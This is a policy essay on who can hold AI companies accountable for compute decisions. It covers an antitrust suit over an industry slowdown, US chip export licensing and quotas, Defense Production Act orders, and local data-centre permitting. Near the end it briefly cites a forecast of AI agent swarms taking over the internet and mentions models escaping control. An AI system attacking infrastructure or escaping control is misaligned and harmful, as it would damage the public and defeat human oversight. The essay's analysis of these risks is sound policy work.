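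A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test whether AI companies can legally agree to slow development. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

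The subscribers must show that an agreement existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that competitors behaved alike has not been enough, and executives who praise an idea on the same day have not necessarily committed their companies to anything. The subscribers must also show what they lost by estimating how good a model they would otherwise have had. Still, successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown even if the case against them would be weak.

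The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run is therefore less open to objection, provided it was not part of a deal. If Congress required every developer to wait, they could all comply without agreeing among themselves.

Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who supports compulsory testing of frontier models, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

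There are reasonable worries on both sides. Companies allowed to discuss safety together can easily move on to prices, release dates or how to keep newcomers out, and an agreed limit on training compute would protect whichever company is already ahead. But if antitrust law deters companies from comparing dangerous test results, each may discover the same danger separately. Regulators could publish guidance on which safety discussions they do not plan to prosecute, but customers could still sue.

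The Defense Production Act offers an older and narrower route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, under government supervision, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. A public official would be present at the companies' discussions, but the agreement would depend on a president who in September dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

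### How the regulators do on the five questions

Europe's AI Office comes closest to being a full forum for frontier developers. They are legally required to answer it, and it can see documents the public can't and impose fines large enough to matter. But its power to ask about compute is limited. Developers must document how much compute they used to train a model, but the office can demand an explanation of how they divide their remaining chips only if it first connects that division to a systemic risk.

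Anyone can complain to the office about a suspected violation, and 高 notes that whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models have separate channels. The office belongs to the European Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss as a whole by a two-thirds vote, and companies can challenge its fines in court. Through the Parliament, a voter in Spain has some distant influence over the office, but a worker in Kenya who loses a job to a model it oversees does not.

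Voters elect the attorneys general of California and New York, so they answer to the public more directly than the AI Office does. But they receive less information than the AI Office, and their fines are so small that only the bad publicity would worry a company of Anthropic's size. Neither state lets ordinary people sue a developer for breaking its safety law, so if an attorney general decides not to act, people who fear a model have to wait for the next election.

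American competition authorities can demand almost any internal document, and the courts can impose much heavier sanctions. But the authorities act mainly for customers and competitors, and politics affects which cases they bring. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which left the commission much less independent of the White House. The subscribers suing over the slowdown don't need an official's permission, but their claim is based on getting a less useful chatbot. Someone who expects to be harmed because developers are moving too fast has no comparable claim under antitrust law.

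## Export licences and emergency orders

The US Commerce Department decides which countries get AI chips, because American companies design most of the world's leading ones and need a licence to sell them in many places. AI regulators and competition authorities can fine a company, but they do not have this power. Inside the United States, the president can require companies to fill government orders first under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

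### How an export licence works

If Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, it applies, as the exporter, to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence. The bureau sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go up through two committees of officials to a cabinet-level board, and then to the president.

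For the most sensitive sales the bureau applies a presumption of denial, so an exporter starts out expecting a refusal. For others it weighs each case on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that reopened sales of the H200 to China, moved chips of that class from the first group to the second. In return, Nvidia must certify that:

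- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they leave.

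If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China could get at most 200,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to add only about 100 applications a year, so a single licensing decision can cover thousands of chips.

An applicant facing refusal gets the reasons and 20 days to reply. It can appeal a final refusal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision by a federal agency. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi used the Administrative Procedure Act to win a court order against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it under a different statute. A company denied an export licence can still argue that the bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it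 can't ask a judge to decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

### From speed limits to country quotas

In October 2022 the bureau began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections between chips. Within weeks Nvidia introduced the A800, which calculated as fast as a restricted chip but had slower connections. The bureau dropped the connection limit a year later. The 2023 rule also required a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, and made exporters notify the bureau about certain chips just below the limit, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's peak speed but plenty of memory, making it good at running trained models.

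The bureau measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau used this unit to divide the world into three tiers under what is usually called the diffusion rule.

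| Tier | Countries | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First | United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | 790 million TPP each through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Lowest | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Poland's basic allowance for three years was about 50,000 H100s (790 million divided by 15,800), half the size of the original block in Memphis. Cloud companies based in the United States could get a general authorisation to build abroad only if they kept at least half their AI compute at home and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

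Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the chip industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The European Commission had objected because the rule treated some EU members worse than others. The quotas remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to issue guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

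### A share of the revenue

The administration changed its policy on chip exports to China several times in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chip there required a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share.

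Both payments raised a legal problem. The 2018 act forbids the bureau from charging for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the administration carried out the second deal by putting a 25% tariff on imports of such chips into the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but the January rule eased licensing only for chips tested in the United States and exported from there. The chips therefore have to enter the country and incur the tariff before they are exported. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) confirms that the tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds.

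The bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If all of them had been H200s, which count the same as H100s by peak speed, they would have added over 40% to the roughly two million H100e that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. But a licence does not oblige anyone to buy or sell, and the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, or about 70,000 chips at the H100's release price. It then stopped shipping them despite having permission, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026), published in November.

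The revenue share makes the security argument harder to believe, because Nvidia's paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price of H200s sold to China does not reduce any danger the chips pose. The administration could answer that it had already judged the sales safe enough and saw no reason to let Nvidia keep all the profit. But officials who can raise money by approving a licence have a motive to approve it that is unrelated to security.

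### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import the best chips can rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

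Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt. Running at 40% of top speed, they would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 12 million TPP threshold is therefore low enough to cover a good deal of ordinary business computing, but the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which are a big use of chips at Chinese online companies.

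The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks the risk of resale to China is too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, so Microsoft can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting one other senior official. The rule also finally repealed the diffusion quotas.

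The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over chip sales and that the rule came out in the week Trump was due to visit China.

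### Three bills in Congress

Congress is trying to settle part of this by statute. Negotiators from both chambers released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It includes language from three bills on chip exports, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). As of 9 December, none of the three was law. The House could vote on the defence bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026), but the Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

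The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 would also have given Congress 30 days to block a chip licence, much as it can with arms sales. This power would be limited, because the president could veto a resolution blocking a licence, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

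As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling by requiring exporters to fit chips with a way to verify their location and to report any that go astray. The semiconductor industry opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the tracking was technically feasible, according to a *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America.

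The MATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to countries of concern and press allies to stop servicing machines already in Chinese factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). This matters most to the Netherlands, because ASML's sales and repairs would depend partly on a US law that Dutch voters had no say in.

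The bills had been on their way into the defence bill since July. They gained momentum after reports linking Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Huang told senators at a hearing on 3 December that China should be able to buy older chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time that day. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to go into the bill.

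### China's draft list

China's government proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American licences mostly cover hardware, while the Chinese draft covers technology such as the methods for making thousands of chips work together.

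A Chinese developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. If the final list keeps this distinction, the developer will have a reason to serve foreign customers from data centres in China, and so use scarce Chinese compute. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

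Until the final list comes into force, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia could soon need permission from one government for the chips and from another for the model, neither of them Malaysia's.

### The Defense Production Act

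Export law applies only when something leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Within the country, the president can issue orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War. Title I of the act contains two powers that could apply to compute.

One power lets a government agency attach a priority rating to an order it needs for national defence, and the supplier must fill that order before unrated ones. If the Army placed a rated order for six months' use of 20,000 of the original 100,000 chips in Memphis, SpaceXAI would have to supply them even though it has rented the site to Anthropic. Anthropic could not claim damages from SpaceXAI for the lost capacity, because the act protects companies that break a contract to obey it. The bureau that issues export licences also runs the Commerce Department's part of this system, and the Pentagon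 routinely uses ratings for military equipment.

The other power, allocation, lets the president direct how much of a material, service or facility goes to which use. Presidents have seldom used it since the Cold War, though in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Before controlling the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, the president must find that the product is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

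No president is publicly known to have used either power to allocate AI chips, but two administrations have used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act on AI companies for other purposes. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Two years later the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude by a deadline, and threatened to invoke the act if it refused (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The deadline passed without an order under the act. The administration instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

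In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials considered using the act to reinstate Huang at Nvidia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The act does not let a president choose a private company's executives, but an official told the *Washington Post* that it could be used to make Nvidia shift production. That threat is serious for a company whose whole output is in demand, and it suggests how power over supply can become a bargaining tool in other disputes.

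Grabow (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have for years stretched "national defense" until the act became a general tool for managing the economy. The legal definition includes energy and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could try to argue that it also covers safety research, and order a developer to set aside 20,000 chips for it, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

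### Rationing metal in the Second World War

The United States once allocated its most important industrial materials on a far larger scale. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and put Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, in charge. The board stopped civilian car production within weeks.

At first it relied on priority ratings, which failed because the armed forces gave top ratings to more orders than the supply of metal could fill. A top rating then no longer guaranteed delivery, since ratings put orders in sequence without limiting their number. The same would happen with chips if every agency could rate its own orders.

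From 1943 the board allocated quantities of steel, copper and aluminium through the Controlled Materials Plan. Before each quarter, the Army, the Navy, the office for civilian supply and other claimants told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and cut the claims to fit. Each claimant then divided its share among contractors, who passed parts of theirs on to suppliers.

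Compute would be easier to ration than steel in some respects. A few companies own most of the chips, and officials could divide chip-hours every quarter much as the board divided tonnes of steel. But the board could calculate how much steel was required from a target for ships or tanks. Officials would have no comparable way to work out how much compute safety research needs, or whether a hospital should get compute before a company running a chatbot.

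Congress and the courts also provided some oversight of the wartime system. In March 1942 Congress gave the president explicit but temporary power to allocate materials. A Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated waste and criticised the board's use of businessmen who stayed on their companies' payrolls. In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) the Supreme Court heard a fuel dealer's challenge but deferred to the government, allowing it to cut off the dealer's supplies for breaking rationing rules. The Court was less deferential in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills because no statute allowed it.

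### Secrecy, discretion and the five questions

The security case for controlling exports is that large amounts of compute can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. There is also a good argument for leaving officials some discretion. They may know from secret intelligence that a buyer works for an army, and a company can quickly design a product to fit just under a published limit, as happened with the A800. This argument is strongest for decisions about particular buyers and much weaker for the general question of whether to sell H200s to China, which Congress could debate in public without exposing informants.

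| Question | Chip export licences | Orders under the Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The president and the agency that issues the order |
| To whom? | Congress, and the applicant in an internal appeal | Congress, and a court if someone sues |
| With what information? | Congressional committees can demand licence files; the public cannot | A finding of scarcity for civilian allocation; military orders may be secret |
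| Under what sanction? | Congress can change the law or cut the budget; courts have little say | Congress can let the powers expire; courts can strike down an order outside the act |
| Does the forum represent those affected? | American voters only | American voters, but displaced customers can't claim damages from the supplier |

The bureau does worse on the first question than the table suggests, because it says other parts of the government wrote the November rule. A committee that calls in the bureau's officials may be questioning people who did not make the decision. Congress has still been a more active forum here than on AI safety. It obtained the licence records, questioned Huang and may soon take the Blackwell decision away from the president. Its interest in chips for China also matches public opinion. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)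 reports a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them.

People who want to use the chips in Kuala Lumpur, São Paulo or Shanghai cannot vote for Congress, and the licence process gives their governments no right to a hearing. Beijing protested in July that the three bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but negotiators kept all three in the defence bill. Giving China a say would defeat the purpose of controls aimed at China, but that reasoning does not apply to Brazil or Thailand. The United States does not treat either as an adversary, yet their companies now need permission because of what someone else might do with the chips. The diffusion rule's withdrawal shows that foreign governments can sometimes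 get a decision reversed by protesting alongside the American chip industry, but because they have no right to an answer, their success depends on how much Washington needs their goodwill.

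## Electricity, land and local consent for data centres

A company that has its chips still needs land, permits and electricity for a data centre. In the United States, many of the officials who can refuse these work for cities, counties and states, and local voters elect some of them. People who live beside a planned data centre often get a hearing, whereas foreign governments have no right to one on an American chip licence.

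### What a company needs before it can build

Suppose a company wants to build a site for 100,000 H100s, which draw about 128 megawatts before cooling.

| What it needs | Who usually decides | How others can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | City council or county board | Lawsuit, or a referendum where state law allows one |
| Grid connection | Local utility, and often the regional grid operator | Complaint to state or federal energy regulators |
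| Power contract | Utility, with approval from the state utility commission | Taking part in the commission's case, then going to court |
| Tax terms | State legislature for sales tax, city or county for property tax | Mainly the next election |

A zoning code lists what owners may build on each plot. If the code allows data centres on a company's plot, staff can approve the plans without a vote. Otherwise the company must apply for a rezoning or a special permit, which usually requires a public hearing and a vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, ended staff-only approval in March 2025. State or local environmental agencies issue separate permits for generators and water.

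Engineers study a proposed grid connection to determine whether the existing lines can carry the extra load and what the utility would have to add. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose five members the president appoints, regulates most of these operators. State utility commissions regulate what customers pay their local utility. Voters elect the commissioners in about ten states, and governors or legislatures choose them in the rest.

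A company that buys $3.4 billion of H100s saves $204 million if it is exempt from a 6% sales tax, and it saves again whenever it replaces the chips. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of the state's data centre exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

### Who pays and who waits

Utilities normally recover the cost of new lines and substations from all their customers over decades. If a utility builds 128 megawatts of capacity for a data centre that uses only half of it, or that closes after five years, households can end up paying the remaining cost.

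State commissions have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years including a start-up period. The 128-megawatt site would eventually pay for about 109 megawatts even if half its chips were idle. The tariff also discouraged companies from reserving power for projects they might never build. AEP Ohio reported that requests for power fell from 30 gigawatts to 13.

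Latitude Media describes such tariffs as essentially binding versions of the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Seven technology companies signed the pledge, according to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* (2026). In September 2026 California's governor, who had vetoed earlier attempts, signed seven bills meant to make the data centre industry cover its own costs (CalMatters, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026).

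The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December, sets a national rule that data centres must pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Before a utility builds anything for a data centre, it must get financial guarantees or other funding from the operator, who may still owe the money after cancelling the contract. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose detailed rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

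Generation costs are harder to assign than the cost of wires. When data centres add demand faster than anyone builds power plants, the wholesale price rises for every customer. PJM pays power plants to be available when needed, and the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day in the year from June 2024 to $270 the year after. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost to data centres. The new law also bars utilities from charging households extra retail costs tied to these facilities, but it will be hard to determine how much of a market-wide price rise any one data centre caused.

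The other dispute is over who gets connected to the grid first. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. It asked for faster studies, clearer transmission costs and new services for customers who can cut their demand when power is short. The orders did not themselves change any rule, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. They also did less than the Trump administration wanted.

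PJM planned to cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November, PJM filed a new proposal to study requests from data centres and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). So a company that applies today does not know how long it will wait or which customers will lose power first.

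### Moratoria and the federal push to build

A local government can also adopt a moratorium, which stops officials from accepting or approving applications for a set period. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted one of the first against data centres in August 2025. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that University of Virginia researchers had reviewed more than 300 moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November 2026. They found 73 passed in June but only 28 in September. The most common length is a year. Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher count for early October, but that count includes outright bans and may include pauses that have expired.

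The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its pause on accepting rezoning and building applications for data centres until 30 June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond and several other places that adopted pauses had no projects pending. Where residents' concerns prompted a moratorium, they were usually about electricity bills, water and other costs. Hunter also reports that voters in ten states decided 47 ballot measures on data centres on 3 November. They approved 33 of the 34 that would restrict data centres and none of the 13 that favoured them.

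New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on permits for large data centres. Its governor's order of 14 July 2026 stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters (2026)). By then, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former mill in the town of Jay (Rockefeller Institute (2026)). Other states, by contrast, are overriding local preferences by law, which Berkman Klein Center (2026) lists among the main trends in data-centre policy.

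The federal government wants data centres built faster. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and in August 2026 he wrote that communities that oppose data centres would end up "backwards and poor". But data centres seldom need a federal permit, so the order and the December law help power plants and transmission lines more than data centres.

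So far the moratoria have delayed very little. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that companies planned about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoria, not counting a separate pause in Texas, and expect 38 gigawatts to come online nationally in 2027. Most of the pauses did not cover the site or permit a project needed, or were too short to delay it. Still, 2.3 gigawatts could power about 1.8 million H100s, not counting the electricity needed for cooling. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers only projects with a known site, so it misses companies that never applied because they expected local opposition.

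AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* argues that local bans on data centres can push projects into neighbouring states with weaker protections, and therefore calls for a federal moratorium. Developers can also challenge bans in court. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data centre is suing Lordstown, Ohio, claiming that it filed its plans before the village banned such projects (CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*).

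Singapore, which has little land or spare power, makes companies compete for permission to build data centres. The government stopped approving them in 2019 and started again in 2022 with a contest run by its economic development and digital agencies. In July 2023 the agencies picked four winners from more than 20 proposals and gave them about 80 megawatts in total, less than the original Memphis block draws. They compared the proposals on energy efficiency and benefit to Singapore's economy. This process comes much closer to deciding who deserves compute than an American permit does, but residents had no vote, and the agencies answer to ministers.

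### How Memphis got Colossus

Memphis voters had little more say over Colossus 1. On 5 June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI would install a supercomputer in a former Electrolux factory in the south-west of the city. The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, which is mostly Black. Leaders of the chamber and of the city-owned utility had negotiated under non-disclosure agreements, and some members of the city council said they learned of the project when the public did. xAI did not need a rezoning because it was reusing a factory in an industrial area, and the council never voted on whether to accept the project.

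The first formal vote was on electricity. The city utility could supply about 50 megawatts from an existing substation, but xAI wanted 150. The utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation whose board must approve any load above 100 megawatts. The board approved the request on 7 November 2024. The president nominates the board's members and the Senate confirms them. Residents can speak at a session before the board meets, but they cannot appeal to a state utility commission, because none regulates TVA.

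By then Colossus had been running for about two months, partly on gas turbines that xAI had brought in on trailers. The turbines had no air permits. The county health department considered permits unnecessary for turbines that stayed less than a year. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 of them for longer.

The public had trouble finding out how many turbines were running. In April the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the permit on behalf of local groups, then published thermal images showing heat from 33. Hundreds of people attended a hearing that month. Unelected health department officials approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, and the law centre appealed to the local air pollution control board. The approval was the first decision that residents could easily appeal, and it came ten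 months after the chips began running.

The city council did vote to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI on nearby neighbourhoods. Greenwood reports that Memphis has since paused new data centres while it works on permanent rules. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different agency issues the permits.

Councils have more power when a project needs something only they can give. In August 2025 Tucson's mayor and council voted 7–0 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data centre that would have used city water. Two months earlier, county supervisors had voted 3–2 to sell and rezone the land. County staff, bound by a confidentiality agreement, had not named the intended user, which local reporters later identified as Amazon. But the builder switched to a design that needed less water and carried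 on outside the city. Arizona's elected utility commission approved the project's power contract in December.

### What local consent covers

Local government does better on the fifth accountability question than any company board or export office, because the people who live with the noise and the bills can vote for the council. They can also petition for a referendum or try to remove officials early, and some local leaders have faced recall elections for supporting data centres (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). Councils usually have to meet and vote in public, so residents know who must explain a decision and to whom.

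Lack of information is the main weakness in local accountability for data centres. A council that does not know who will use a site, or how many generators it will have, cannot question the company properly, and neither can voters. The council's power to sanction the company also weakens over time. Before construction it can refuse the project, which Grant and Keohane would class as control rather than accountability. Once the building is running, local officials can mostly only enforce the conditions they wrote into the permits. Voters have less direct influence over grid operators than over councils, since residents of Ohio or Virginia can reach PJM only through their state governments or a case at FERC.

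The bodies that approve data centres decide about power, water, noise and money, but not about who uses the chips or for what. xAI did not need a vote in Memphis to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Anthropic does not need one to move chips from safety research to capabilities research.

A council would struggle to use a permit to control how a data centre's compute is allocated. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that when a government demands property in return for a permit, the demand must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportionate to it. A council can make a data centre pay for a road that its lorries will wear out, but a court would probably strike down a demand for 10,000 chips for safety research.

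A city can ask for more in a voluntary agreement. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed data centre, and a city could in principle ask for computing time for its university or hospitals instead. But it would be bargaining for its own residents. A town that gains jobs and property tax from a data centre has little reason to reject it over jobs that its models may eliminate in another state, and the workers there have no vote in the town. A council that does refuse a data centre also can't choose which work stops. The company loses capacity that it might have used for both safety and capabilities research, and its managers decide which to cut.

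## The argument that compute should be under public authority

Some critics of the industry want a public body to have a say in how companies use their compute, not only in where they build. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Some decisions about compute seriously affect people outside the company that makes them.
2. Whoever makes such a decision should be accountable to the people it seriously affects.
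3. Boards, investors and customers do not make companies accountable to those people.
4. Existing public rules do not cover the decisions.
5. A public body would do better, at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises are true, a public body should have authority over the decisions that the first one describes. That authority could be limited to a regulator demanding figures and reasons from a company and fining it for bad answers, or it could extend to officials deciding which team or customer gets the chips. The first four premises show at most that affected people lack a forum, so they support the regulator. The argument for having officials allocate the chips depends almost entirely on the fifth.

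### Whether moving chips harms anyone

An allocation decision can harm outsiders only after researchers discover something, the company uses or releases the resulting model, and the model escapes control or a criminal misuses it. Governments could act at any of those later stages, when they would know more about the danger. A single decision may also have little effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

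That estimate is for a delay during which the company's other research continued. Giving most of a company's chips to AI research could have a much larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. More compute would speed up that process. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

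This is one executive's forecast, and a company about to sell shares may benefit if people think its products are powerful. But the premise can be true even if the forecast is unlikely to come true. If a transfer of chips raised the probability of a $200 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost to other people would be

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so the premise is convincing only for very large transfers of compute to work that could plausibly cause serious harm.

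Caution can harm outsiders too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a public body that slowed AI down could take credit for the accidents it prevented, but would also have to answer for the people who died waiting for cures.

### Who can demand an answer

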